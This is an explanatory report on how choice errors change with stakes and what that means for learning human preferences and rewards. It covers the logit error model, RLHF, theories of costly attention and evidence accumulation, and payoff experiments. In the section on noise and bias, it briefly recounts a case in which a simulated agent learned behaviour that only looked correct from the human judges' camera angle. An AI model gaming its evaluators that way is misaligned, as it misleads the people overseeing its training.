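# Do people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and what that means for learning their preferences

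## Choice errors, stakes and the standard model of noisy choice

People make a choice error when they pick an option that serves their own goals less well than another available option, or that differs from a known correct answer. A shopper who pays $11 for a kettle that the shop next door sells for $10 has probably made one. Psychologists have studied these errors for about a century and economists for decades. Computer scientists have also had a reason to study them since about 2000, because a machine that learns what people want from their choices has to allow for their mistakes.

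The stakes of a choice are what the chooser gains by picking the better option instead of the worse one, which is a dollar in the kettle example. Most people would expect fewer errors at higher stakes, since people look harder and take longer over important choices, but how many fewer is much less obvious. The formula behind most preference-learning systems implies that errors almost vanish as the stakes grow. Researchers like the formula partly because it is mathematically convenient, so its popularity is not much evidence that people behave that way.

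The learner needs to know how often people make mistakes because every choice has two possible explanations. Someone who picks A over B may prefer A, or may prefer B and have picked A by mistake. A single choice is nearly enough to show which option the person prefers if mistakes are rare, but if they are common, the learner should observe the choice many times before drawing a conclusion.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a broader version of this argument in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, where he calls the error model "the main affair". A model that predicts human behaviour perfectly can only reproduce it, mistakes included. To do better than the person, a system needs a model of mistakes to specify which parts of the behaviour to throw out.

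Choices alone do not supply a model of people's errors. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the same behaviour fits both a person who pursues some goals imperfectly and a person who perversely works against the opposite goals, and that a preference for simpler explanations does not determine which is correct. The obvious place to look for an error model is situations in which a researcher already knows which option is better.

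### Errors, tastes and biases

People sometimes choose differently at high stakes because they are cautious about large risks, not because they make more or fewer errors. Someone who would flip a coin for $20 instead of taking a sure $9 may well prefer a sure $9,000 to a coin flip for $20,000. The gamble pays more on average in both cases, so a researcher who scored it as the correct answer would wrongly record more errors at higher stakes. The clearest evidence therefore comes from choices where one option is better for practically anybody, such as the same kettle at a lower price.

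Another approach is to let people judge their own choices. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) paid laboratory subjects to report which axioms, or general rules of consistent choice, they wanted their decisions to satisfy. One such rule is not to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The subjects then chose between lotteries and got a chance to reconsider any choice that broke a rule they had endorsed. Many revised the choice to fit the rule, which makes the original choice an error by their own standard. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) sets out a rival reading, that some people may regard their violations as rational and keep them on purpose. Only a handful of experiments have tried to distinguish mistakes from deliberate violations, so violating an axiom is weaker evidence of error than buying an overpriced kettle.

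Errors can be noise, which scatters randomly around the better option, or bias, which leans the same way each time. More data averages out noise but does not correct bias. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) recounts a case in which human judges watched a simulated agent from one camera angle, and the agent learned behaviour that looked right only from that angle. Adding more judges at the same angle would not have corrected the mistake.

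Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects, loss aversion, anchoring and the misjudgement of very high and very low probabilities among the systematic errors that a pure noise model misses. *Human irrationality* (2021) represents some biases separately from noise. For example, it treats short-sightedness as giving too little weight to future rewards, and optimism as a false belief about what actions lead to. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a noise model can approximate many known biases, provided the learner estimates the amount of noise instead of assuming it.

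### How machines learn rewards from choices

Reward learning infers a reward function, a numerical score of outcomes, from what people do. Researchers turned to it because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that most kinds of evidence about rewards can be treated as a person picking an option from a set. Someone comparing two robot movements chooses between the two they are shown, while someone demonstrating a movement chooses from every movement they could have made. Switching a robot off is also a choice, since the person could have left it running.

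The learner starts with many candidate reward functions. After each observed choice, it becomes more confident in the candidates under which that choice was likely and less confident in the others. To do this, it needs an error model, which is a formula for how likely a person is to make each choice given a reward function.

The best-known use of the idea is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a basic process of three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons from labellers, who see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and use these to fit a reward model. This is usually a language model with an extra output that gives each answer a single score. Finally, they train the original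 model to produce answers that score well. Fitting the reward model raises the score of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The adjustment is large when the reward model had ranked the pair wrongly and very small when it already scored the chosen answer much higher.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, which also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. It remains central to matters like style, where a program can't check the answers and errors are hardest to tell from tastes. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a project whose labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, even after a screening that favoured labellers who agreed with the researchers. If every disagreement came from independent slips, and all pairs were equally hard, each labeller would be picking the better answer about 84% of the time. But some of the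 disagreement is surely taste, so the true error rate is lower. The usual method does not separate errors from tastes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the related point that pooling many people's comparisons yields a single aggregate score rather than a neutral "human preference".

### The logit model

The standard error model is the logit model, which AI researchers also call Boltzmann rationality and, for pairs of options, the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the chance of picking an option proportional to exp(β × its reward). With two options this becomes

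P(better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)),

where the gap is the difference in reward between the options, in other words the stakes. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity the person always picks the better option. An equivalent form is often easier to work with. The log-odds of a correct choice, meaning the natural logarithm of the chance of the better choice divided by the chance of the worse one, equal β × gap.

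The idea goes back to experiments on perception. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace it to the psychologists Thurstone and Luce. Researchers in their field asked subjects which of two lights or sounds was more intense, and the answers were erratic when the two were close but became more reliable as the difference grew. Economists later replaced intensity with payoffs. The formula can be derived by assuming that attention takes effort or that people settle for good enough, among other ways, but using it doesn't require accepting any of these derivations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local approximation to a complicated process and does not claim that human values are literally logistic.

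Only the product of β and the gap appears in the formula. Multiplying every reward by k therefore has exactly the same effect as multiplying β by k:

β × (k × gap) = (k × β) × gap.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example using temperature, which is 1/β. Doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every gap in reward, and it lowers a simulated labeller's accuracy on a pair from 90% to 75%. This is because 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and halving the log-odds takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1.

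A researcher therefore cannot estimate β and the scale of the rewards separately from choices alone. Bierlaire explains in *Note on the scale parameter* that economists usually set β to 1 for this reason and let the estimated rewards absorb it. Standard RLHF does the same. Kaufmann and colleagues add that estimating β itself requires a reward function that is already known, for calibration. Until someone fixes the units of reward, a value such as β = 1 carries no information about people.

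The other consequence is that a fixed β already makes errors shrink quickly as stakes grow. With β = 1 and a gap of 1, the error rate is 27%. Multiplying the stakes by ten cuts it to 0.0045%, or about one choice in 22,000. Goeree and colleagues present the general pattern as a virtue of the approach, since serious mistakes ought to be rarer than trivial ones. RLHF inherits the pattern because standard methods treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback (*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, 2026). But the speed of the fall is a strong empirical claim, and it can be wrong. McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999) studied how play in simple two-person games varied with the size of the payoffs, and found little support for the logit model's predictions about payoff size.

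Other formulas behave differently. Under Luce's original rule, the chance of picking an option is its payoff divided by the sum of the payoffs, so raising all payoffs in proportion does not change these chances. An option worth 2 is chosen over one worth 1 two times in three, and an option worth 20 is chosen over one worth 10 equally often. Goeree and colleagues prefer the logit form for other reasons. Luce's rule breaks down with negative payoffs, and adding the same constant to every payoff changes its predictions when it should not.

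Another alternative is a constant error rate, or tremble, which is a fixed chance of choosing at random whatever the stakes. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a mixture that Christiano and coworkers used in 2017, in which the labeller follows the logit model 90% of the time and picks at random otherwise. Half of the random picks are wrong, so the error rate never drops below 5%, however much better one option is.

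### The stakes exponent

Comparing evidence from perception tasks, mortgages and game shows requires a common measure of how fast errors fall as the stakes rise. This report uses the stakes exponent, a term coined here. It is the number k for which the log-odds of a correct choice are proportional to the stakes raised to the power k. With a fixed β, the log-odds are proportional to the stakes themselves, so k is 1. If the error rate doesn't depend on the stakes, k is 0. A single exponent may not fit real behaviour at all stakes. In the mixture with a 5% floor, for example, the exponent drifts towards 0 as the gap grows. The exponent is therefore best read as a description of a particular range of stakes.

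Small differences in the exponent lead to large differences in the error rate. Each case in the table starts with β = 1 at stakes of 1, which gives an error rate of 27%.

| Stakes exponent | Errors at 10 times the stakes | Errors at 100 times the stakes | β that fits the choices at 100 times the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0045% | effectively none | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.0045% | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 14% | 4% | 0.03 |
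| 0 | 27% | 27% | 0.01 |

In the rows for 0.5 and 0.25, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, yet the β that describes them falls, because the logit model multiplies β by the gap. If the gap grows a hundredfold and the log-odds grow only tenfold, β must fall to a tenth of its old value. In general, β applied to absolute rewards must change in proportion to the stakes raised to the power (exponent − 1), so for any exponent between 0 and 1, both errors and β fall as the stakes rise. β rises with the stakes only if the exponent is above 1, which would mean that errors shrink even faster than the standard model implies.

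Whether rationality rises with stakes therefore depends on how reward is measured. Suppose 27% of shoppers pay $11 for a kettle they could have bought for $10, and 4% pay $110 for a bicycle they could have bought for $100. The stakes are ten times higher for the bicycle, and the exponent is 0.5. An analyst who measures reward in dollars will find that β falls from 1 to 0.32 per dollar, while one who measures it as a percentage of the price will see a 10% saving both times and find that β rises from 0.1 to 0.32 per percentage point. Most people who say that rationality rises with stakes are probably thinking of something like the percentage measure, but a learner that adds up rewards across small and large decisions has to use dollars. If it keeps the β that fitted small choices, it will overestimate β on the large ones, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*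 found that overestimating β is particularly harmful to reward inference.

The level of β depends partly on the choice of units, but an experimenter can measure how errors change between a $1 choice and a $10 choice. Money is an imperfect measure of the stakes, because an extra dollar may matter less to someone who is already getting a thousand. If the value of a prize grew as the square root of its size, a person with a constant β who chose between a prize and nothing would show a stakes exponent of 0.5 in money. This effect should be slight for sums that are small relative to a person's wealth, but it could be large for life-changing prizes.

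## What theories of noisy choice predict when stakes rise

A person who could think without effort or limit would never make a choice error, whatever the stakes. Theories of noisy choice explain errors by adding some obstacle, such as the effort of paying attention or a willingness to settle for an option that is almost the best. These obstacles respond differently to stakes, so two theories can fit the same choices equally well at $1 and still predict error rates at $10 that differ by a factor of several thousand.

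### Paying for attention

Take a choice between two options, one of which pays S more than the other, so that S is the stakes. The chooser has no initial reason to favour either option but can find out more by paying attention. Let p be the chance of ending up with the better option, from 1/2 for a blind guess to 1 for certainty, and let C(p) be the cost of enough attention to reach p. The chooser picks p to maximise

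S × p − C(p).

The best p satisfies S = C′(p), where C′(p) is the slope of the cost curve. People keep studying the options until the added cost of a little more accuracy equals the added benefit. How much errors fall as stakes rise depends on how quickly this slope increases with p.

One can predict very little without knowing the shape of the curve. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) shows that models of costly attention, including those that put a hard limit on attention, share two conditions. People make the best use of whatever they have learned, and they could not earn more in total by swapping the attention they paid to one problem with the attention they paid to another. In the paper's example, a right answer to problem A is worth 10 or 20, depending on which of two equally likely states is true, and a right answer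 to problem B is always worth 10. Someone who is right two times in three on A and three times in four on B earns 17.50 on average from the pair. Swapping the two levels of attention would raise that to 17.92 with the same total attention, so no attention cost can explain the behaviour.

For the two-option choice above, the swapping condition requires only that accuracy not fall when the stakes rise. Accuracy can stay the same, so a stakes exponent of 0 is compatible with costly attention, as is any positive exponent. Choking under pressure, where very high pay makes people perform worse, would violate the condition.

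Rational inattention, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims introduced, gets a sharper prediction by specifying the cost. It measures uncertainty by Shannon entropy, a quantity from communication engineering, and charges a price λ for each unit of uncertainty that the person removes. One motivation is a person who learns by asking yes-or-no questions and pays the same amount for each. For two options that look equally promising at the start, the cost is

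C(p) = λ × [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

Its slope is λ × ln(p / (1 − p)), which is λ times the log-odds of a correct choice. Setting the slope equal to S gives

log-odds = S / λ.

This is the logit model with β = 1/λ, and the stakes exponent is 1. Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* proves the result for any number of options, provided the chooser can't tell them apart before investigating. It also shows that multiplying all payoffs by some number has the same effect on choices as dividing the cost of information by that number.

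The proof gave the logit model a firmer basis than an older derivation, which adds random noise to the payoff of each option and yields the logit formula only if that noise follows an extreme value distribution. Matějka and McKay observe that there is no clear economic or psychological reason why it should. The logit model and a model with ordinary bell-curve noise are hard to tell apart at low stakes, but their predictions differ greatly at high stakes. A person who errs 27% of the time at stakes of 1 would err about once in 22,000 choices at stakes of 10 under the logit model, and about once in three billion with bell-curve noise.

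The entropy cost of near-certainty is low. Knowing perfectly which option is better costs only 0.69λ, and going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy costs about an eighth as much as going from a guess to 90%. That is why errors vanish so quickly in the model. The model seems to fit poorly when someone checks the small print of a mortgage, because the last few doubts can take longer to settle than all the rest.

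If the last gains in accuracy take a lot of attention, errors fall more slowly as stakes rise. Suppose the slope of the cost curve is λ times the square of the log-odds. Then the log-odds equal the square root of S/λ, and the stakes exponent is 1/2. If the slope is λ times the cube of the log-odds, the exponent is 1/3. For any exponent between 0 and 1, there is an attention cost function that produces it, so the idea that people weigh attention against reward does not by itself support a fixed β.

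In another version of the theory, people have a fixed capacity for attention. Scaling up every payoff then has no effect on their choices, and the exponent is 0. But a person who spreads that capacity over several choices will still give more of it to the important ones. A student with an hour for an exam spends more time on the ten-mark questions than on the one-mark questions, but making the whole exam count double doesn't give the student more time. If attention is measured by entropy, choices that draw on the same capacity follow a logit model with a common β. With the same people, a researcher would therefore find an exponent of 1 by comparing high-stakes and low-stakes choices within one session, but 0 by raising the pay for the whole session.

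Rational inattention can also produce errors that favor one option. Suppose someone starts out 80% confident that a familiar option is better than an unfamiliar one. Under the entropy cost, they pay no attention until the stakes exceed about 1.4λ. Below that, they always take the familiar option and are wrong 20% of the time. At stakes of 2λ, their overall error rate falls to 12%, but when the unfamiliar option is better, they still choose the familiar one 53% of the time. An observer who assumed plain logit noise would conclude that they like the familiar option for its own sake.

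### Evidence that arrives a little at a time

Psychologists have a more mechanical account of the same trade-off. In the drift-diffusion model, noisy evidence about the two options accumulates over time, and the person chooses when it reaches a threshold in favour of one of them. The average speed at which evidence builds up for the better option is the drift. A cautious person sets a high threshold and takes longer but makes fewer errors. When the starting point favours neither option, the log-odds of a correct choice are

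2 × drift × threshold / (variance of the noise).

Stakes can enter this formula through the drift or the threshold. If a larger difference in value is easier to see, the drift rises with the stakes. If the drift is proportional to that difference and the threshold stays the same, the log-odds are also proportional to the difference, as in the logit model. But an experimenter can also raise the payment for a right answer while keeping the question equally hard, for example by paying $10 instead of $1 for saying which of two lights is brighter. The drift then stays the same, and errors fall only if the person becomes more cautious, which means raising the threshold.

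*Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (Che and Mierendorff, 2018) describes deciding how long to investigate as a stopping problem, in which the person stops when more accuracy is no longer worth the delay. In the drift-diffusion model, if every second of delay is equally bad, the best threshold is the one that makes L + sinh(L) proportional to the stakes. Here L is the log-odds of choosing correctly, and sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially when L is large. At low stakes, the log-odds rise in proportion to the stakes. At high stakes, the error rate becomes roughly inversely proportional to the stakes. For example, a tenfold increase in stakes reduces a 27% error rate to 2.7%, which is 600 times the logit prediction.

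This model and rational inattention both describe people who gather information optimally, but their predictions differ widely because they treat the cost of a further look differently. Che and Mierendorff point out that under rational inattention, the cost of the same investigation depends on what the person already believes. For someone who is nearly sure, another look has a very low cost because it will probably remove little uncertainty. When the cost is time, each second costs the same whether the person is 60% or 99.9% sure. Other theorists have derived the entropy cost from diffusion models too, so evidence that people use an accumulation process doesn't establish which curve is right.

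Decision times are less helpful here than they seem. *Risky Decisions and the Opportunity Cost of Time* (Hausfeld and Resnjanskij, 2018) models people as thinking until the gain in accuracy from another second, multiplied by the difference in value between the options, equals what that second is worth elsewhere. A small difference makes the decision less important, which is a reason to spend less time on it, but it also makes the better option harder to spot, which may be a reason to spend more. So people who agonise over trivial choices are not necessarily irrational, and slow choices can contain more errors because hard choices take longer. When the researchers charged subjects for their time, they lowered their thresholds for deciding and made more mistakes, as both models predict.

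### Effort and flat payoffs

Experimental economists reached a similar theory by asking how much they had to pay their subjects. In *Monetary Rewards and Decision Cost in Experimental Economics*, Smith and Walker (1993) proposed that subjects balance rewards against the effort of deciding. They surveyed 31 studies and found that in nearly all of them, higher rewards reduced the scatter of decisions around the predicted outcome. In several, the average decision also moved closer to the prediction.

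Many of these experiments asked for a number, such as a bid or a quantity, so errors could be large or small. Suppose the expected loss is S times the variance of a person's decisions around the best one, and that precision takes effort equal to c divided by the variance. The sum of loss and effort is smallest when the variance is √(c/S). Multiplying the payoffs by 16 then cuts the variance to a quarter and halves the typical deviation, but the expected loss of money still quadruples. A different assumption about effort would change these numbers, but the example shows that people can become more accurate and still lose more money through their mistakes.

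By the same reasoning, small deviations from a theory's predictions are excusable when they lose people little money. Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, argued that economists should judge bidders more by the expected earnings they give up than by how far their bids are from the theoretical optimum. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose you value the prize at $8 and have one rival, who always bids half their value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $10. If you care only about average earnings, your best bid is $4, which wins 80% of the time and earns $3.20 on average. A bid of $4.50 earns $3.15. The 50-cent mistake costs only five cents on average because expected earnings change little near the best bid. Harrison concluded that the auction evidence was too weak to reject the simple theory.

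The critique matters for any test of whether stakes reduce errors, because the stakes are the amount that a better decision would add to a subject's earnings, which can be tiny even when the prize is large. Multiplying every payoff by 20 raises the cost of that 50-cent mistake from five cents to a dollar, which may or may not be worth the subject's trouble to avoid.

Cox, Smith and Walker (1992) disputed this explanation of the auction results in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-price Auctions*, a reply with the same title as Harrison's paper. They objected that Harrison had looked only at median losses. Median bids seldom win, so changing them hardly affects earnings. They cite Daniel Friedman's remark that by this standard, even four or more subjects bidding at random would count as negligible misbehaviour. In one series of their own experiments, subjects earned $22.48 on average, but would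 have earned $48.42 by bidding as the simple theory predicts. They also argued that standard theory has people choose the option with the highest payoff however small its advantage, so if the size of the advantage matters, people must care about something besides money, such as effort.

In *Rewards, Experience and Decision Costs in First Price Auctions*, Smith and Walker (1993) raised payoffs to as much as 20 times their normal level. The random scatter in bids fell, but the systematic tendency to bid above the simple theory's optimum did not. That tendency may not be an error, since a bidder who dislikes risk has good reason to bid more and win more often.

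### Settling for good enough

Jeon and colleagues derive the logit model without assuming a cost of attention. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or accept something good enough instead of searching for the best. In their version, a person's expected reward falls short of the best available by an amount ε. Many patterns of choice would produce the same shortfall, so they pick the one with the greatest entropy, reasoning that it adds no further assumptions. That pattern is the logit model, with a larger ε giving a smaller β.

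The derivation applies to one choice at a time, and its consequences for stakes depend on what happens to ε from one choice to the next. With two options, the expected loss is the error rate times the stakes. Therefore

error rate = ε / S, and log-odds = ln(S/ε − 1).

If people tolerate a fixed expected loss per choice, the log-odds of choosing correctly grow only with the logarithm of the stakes. Someone who errs 27% of the time at $1 tolerates an expected loss of about 27 cents. They would err 2.7% of the time at $10 and 0.27% at $100, and the β that fits their choices would fall from 1 to 0.36 to 0.06. At stakes below about 54 cents, an expected loss of 27 cents would require them to err more than half the time, so presumably they just guess. The fixed-loss argument is awkward for reward learning because it supports the logit formula for each choice separately but implies a different β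 at every level of stakes.

People might instead tolerate a loss in proportion to what is at stake. Someone who is content to lose 27 cents on the dollar will err 27% of the time whatever the stakes, so the exponent is 0. A plausible example is a shopper who worries about a dollar on a kettle but not about ten dollars on a bicycle.

β can stay fixed if a person has a single tolerance for the total loss across many choices, because the maximum-entropy solution then gives all those choices the same β. But the person would have to count losses on the kettle and the house toward the same total, and be careless almost only about the kettle. That might be sensible, but it is a further assumption about people that maximum entropy doesn't support.

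### Values judged against the range on offer

All the theories so far assume that the mind registers $10 as ten times $1, but another group of theories does not. In the economist Nathaniel Wilcox's contextual utility model, people compare two gambles by dividing the difference in their values by the range between the best and worst outcomes on offer. Suppose an experimenter multiplies every prize by ten, so that the largest is $100 instead of $10. If value is proportional to money, the difference and the range both grow tenfold, and the error rate stays the same. The model still predicts fewer errors when the difference grows and the range does not.

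In range-adaptation models, the brain represents value by how fast nerve cells fire. A limited range of firing rates has to cover everything from a coffee to a car, so the brain adjusts its scale to fit the values it has encountered recently. These models predict that once people adapt to a long run of large choices, they make as many errors as they would in a long run of small ones. When large and small choices are mixed, the large ones set the scale, and people make most of their errors on the small ones. Models with a fixed capacity for attention predict the same pattern.

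Adaptation may be only partial. If the mind divides values by the square root of their range, multiplying all payoffs by 100 multiplies the log-odds by 10, so the stakes exponent is 0.5. In general, dividing by the range raised to the power a gives an exponent of 1 − a.

Efficient-coding theories explain why a mind would work like this. A system with limited precision does best to devote it to the values it encounters most often. People buy groceries every week and a house once or twice in a lifetime, so on this view they may judge differences of a dollar finely and differences of $10,000 coarsely. Their errors would then exceed what a fixed β predicts by the most in the decisions with the highest stakes.

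Luce's ratio rule belongs to the same group. So does a version that Goeree and colleagues mention, which raises each payoff to a power to adjust how sharply people respond to payoffs.

The error rate can also stay flat as stakes rise because some mistakes are slips, such as misreading a label or pressing the wrong button, that don't depend on the size of the payoff. These slips can occur alongside the errors described by any of the other theories. They are easy to ignore at low stakes, but may make up most of the remaining mistakes at high stakes.

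### Why a good fit is weak evidence

We might be able to choose between these theories by checking which fits the data. The most influential attempt to do this in games uses quantal response equilibrium, a model in which every player chooses noisily, usually by the logit formula, and correctly anticipates how noisily the others will choose. It has matched behaviour in many experiments where standard game theory failed.

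Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that such success can be uninformative. For any finite game and any pattern of play in which each option is sometimes chosen, some distribution of noise makes that pattern an equilibrium. This holds even if the noise must be independent across options or must have the same distribution for every option, but not if both restrictions apply.

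The result also holds for a single person, where it is easiest to see. Suppose one option is worth 1 and another is worth 2. Only the first has noise, which is +2 with probability 90% and −18 with probability 10%, so it averages zero. The worse option then looks like it is worth 3 nine times out of ten, so the model perfectly fits a person who picks it 90% of the time. For the same reason, Haile and colleagues note, choices in a single game carry no information about the players' payoffs unless the noise is restricted. A machine trying to learn someone's rewards from their choices would have the same problem.

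Goeree and colleagues replied that applied work almost always assumes independent and identically distributed noise. This assumption rules out the example above, because the worse of two options can never be chosen more often than the better one. They added that predictions become stricter still when one model has to cover several versions of an experiment.

Predictions about stakes depend on that last step, which Haile and colleagues call invariance. It requires the noise to stay the same when the payoffs change. They were not sure this was reasonable, since larger payoffs might well come with larger noise. They reported that researchers had typically estimated a new β for each version of an experiment, and that studies that tried to use a single noise distribution across versions often did badly. If β is estimated separately at every level of stakes, the model can reproduce any of the exponents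 discussed here, so a researcher who wants to learn how fast errors fall has to estimate β at one level and test it at another.

The table starts every theory from an error rate of 27% at stakes of 1 and raises the stakes tenfold.

| Theory | Predicted error curve | Errors at 10 times the stakes | Stakes exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in payoffs, bell-curve shape | Falls faster than exponentially | About 1 in 3 billion | 1 at low stakes, rising towards 2 |
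| Costly attention, entropy cost | Falls exponentially | 0.0045% | 1 |
| Costly attention, slope rising with the square of the log-odds | Falls more slowly | 4% | 0.5 |
| Fixed attention capacity for each choice | Flat | 27% | 0 |
| Evidence accumulation, drift proportional to the gap, fixed threshold | Falls exponentially | 0.0045% | 1 |
| Evidence accumulation, equal difficulty, best threshold | Falls roughly as 1/stakes | 2.7% | 1 at low stakes, drifting to 0 |
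| Evidence accumulation, equal difficulty, fixed threshold | Flat | 27% | 0 |
| Decision cost (Smith and Walker) | Falls at a speed that depends on the cost of effort | Below 27% | Above 0 |
| Satisficing, fixed expected loss per choice | Falls as 1/stakes | 2.7% | Drifts to 0 |
| Satisficing, fixed share of the stakes | Flat | 27% | 0 |
| Full adaptation to the range of values | Flat | 27% | 0 |
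| Partial adaptation to the range of values | Falls slowly | Between 0.0045% and 27% | Between 0 and 1 |
| Constant error rate | Flat | 27% | 0 |

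## Experiments that raise the payoffs in perception tasks, games and lotteries

Perception tasks are well suited to measuring how fast errors fall as stakes rise, because a researcher can change what a right answer is worth without changing the question. In most of the experiments below, people made fewer errors when they stood to earn more, but the improvement was small and much less than a fixed β predicts.

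### Paying people to look harder

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (2018), Dean and Neligh showed students a screen of 100 red and blue balls. Either 49 or 51 were red, with equal probability, and the students had to say which. There was no time limit, so anyone could count the balls to be certain of the answer, but very few did. Each of the 52 students answered 50 questions at each of four levels of pay. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point was a 1% chance of winning $40. The researchers paid in chances instead of dollars because, in standard theory, a 10% chance of a prize is worth twice as much as a 5% chance, even to someone who values a second $20 less than the first.

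Accuracy rose from 67% at 5 points to 75% at 95 points. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, reanalysed the data, and their figures work out to 71% at 40 points and 72% at 70. With a fixed β, someone who is right 67% of the time for 5 points would be right 99.6% of the time for 40 points, and would make about one error in 600,000 questions for 95 points. A stakes exponent of about 0.16 fits the accuracy at the lowest and highest rewards. As the reward rose nineteenfold, the students' β per point fell to a twelfth.

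The entropy cost of attention, which leads to the logit model, fails for the same reason. Its only free parameter is the cost of information, so accuracy at one level of pay determines accuracy at all the others. When Dean and Neligh estimated that parameter separately at each level, it rose steeply with pay. Two less demanding theories also do badly. One says that people gather evidence until another second isn't worth the delay, and the other that they tolerate a fixed expected loss per question. Both predict that someone who is right 67% of the time will be right about 98% of the time when the pay is 19 times higher.

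These figures average over very different students, which can make accuracy look less responsive to pay than it is. Some students scored close to 50% at both the lowest and the highest pay, and others close to 100%. Dean and Neligh therefore repeated the test student by student. In 66 of the 221 comparisons between two levels of pay, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the entropy cost predicts, and in 8 it rose significantly faster. They also found that 29% of the students were best described as completely inattentive. If those students guessed every time, the exponent for the rest would be about 0.19, which is not much higher than for the whole group.

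A cost function with one more free parameter fits far better. It raises the entropy cost to a power, which Dean and Neligh estimate at 4.2, so the cost of each further gain in information rises quickly. When accuracy is not far above chance, the information gained is proportional to the square of the log-odds of a correct answer. Its cost therefore grows as roughly the 8.5th power of the log-odds, while the benefit grows in direct proportion to them. Equating marginal cost and marginal benefit makes the log-odds proportional to the stakes raised to the power 1/7.5, or about 0.13.

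Another of Dean and Neligh's experiments shows that noise depends on all the available options. Its 28 subjects could take a sure 50 points or an option that paid slightly more if 51 balls were red, but clearly less if 49 were. They had little to gain from finding out which was true, and when the second option was the better one, they chose it only 28% of the time. Dean and Neligh then added a third option that paid 100 points if 49 balls were red and nothing otherwise. This gave people a good reason to look carefully, and they chose the second option 56% of the time when it was the best. In a model with a fixed amount of noise, adding an option can only make people choose the old ones less often. A learner that estimated β from choices between the first two options would have been wrong about the same two options once the third was added.

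In these experiments, the researchers paid each student for one randomly chosen question, so with 200 questions a right answer for 95 points was worth only about 19 cents on average.

In *Attention and Social Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2026) recruited 600 people online and showed each of them 20 grids of 225 balls, 115 in one colour and 110 in the other. Half of the participants earned 5 cents for each correct guess about the majority colour, and half earned $1.25. Accuracy was 63% in the first group and 69% in the second, which gives an exponent of 0.13. Each person faced only one level of pay, so nobody could shift effort from low-paying questions to high-paying ones.

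The better-paid group spent about 30 seconds on each grid instead of 18. Looking ten seconds longer was associated with a gain of 3.2 percentage points in accuracy. At $1.25 per answer, that gain is worth 4 cents, or about $14 an hour. If looking longer caused the gain, that was a decent but not irresistible wage, and many people may have had good reason to stop when they did, so a low stakes exponent doesn't have to mean that people are careless with money.

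Dasaratha and He also asked 393 other people to estimate how accurate the two groups had been. Only 55% expected the better-paid group to do better, and 25% expected it to do worse. These participants later examined grids themselves, knowing that they would see an earlier participant's guess before giving a final answer. They spent significantly less time looking when the guess was going to come from someone with low pay. Rational inattention predicts that they would look at least as hard in that case, since the guess would be less reliable, and so does a model in which each second of gathering evidence lowers utility by the same amount.

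### When looking longer doesn't help

More pay can reduce errors only if people can do something to improve their answers. Caplin and colleagues tested whether people have a fixed capacity for each choice, in which case accuracy should not change with pay. They clearly rejected a fixed capacity for the coloured balls and two other tasks, but not for every task they examined.

The sharpest contrast comes from an experiment by Ambuj Dewan and Nathaniel Neligh in which 81 people counted between 38 and 42 dots on a screen and judged whether an angle was 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees. A right answer earned a 1% to 100% chance of winning a prize. Figures reported by Caplin and colleagues imply that in the quarter of questions with the lowest pay, people were right about 48% of the time on dots and 45% on angles. In the quarter with the highest pay, accuracy rose to about 71% on dots but was still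 around 45% on angles. Recounting dots catches mistakes, but looking longer at an angle apparently doesn't. The exponent is roughly 0.3 for dots, if all the wrong answers are treated as equally tempting, and 0 for angles.

The prize was $10 in some sessions and $20 in others. If people were sharing a fixed capacity among their choices, the larger prize should not have made them more accurate overall. But accuracy on the dot task was 2 to 7 percentage points higher in the $20 sessions. With only about 40 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

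In a third task, people looked at 24 polygons and said whether more of them had seven sides or nine. A right answer earned a 1% to 32% chance of winning $10. Accuracy rose from 63% at the lowest pay to 68% at the highest, for an exponent of 0.1. Making the question easier raised accuracy more than paying 32 times as much. At the lowest pay, people were right 58% of the time when the two counts differed by one and 72% of the time when they differed by six. Raising the pay to its highest level added about 1 point in the first case and 8 points in the second. Pay also had little effect when people had to say whether three or four of seven equations were correct, but accuracy on that task started at 83%, which left less room for improvement.

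The entropy cost also fails to account for difficulty. Dean and Neligh ran a version of the ball task in which a correct answer always paid $10, but the number of red balls varied more widely, at most from 41 to 60. People had to choose one option if there were 50 or fewer and the other if there were more. The entropy cost implies that they would do equally well with 51 red balls and with 60, because the payoffs are the same. But they made most of their mistakes when the number was close to 50, and each ball further away raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

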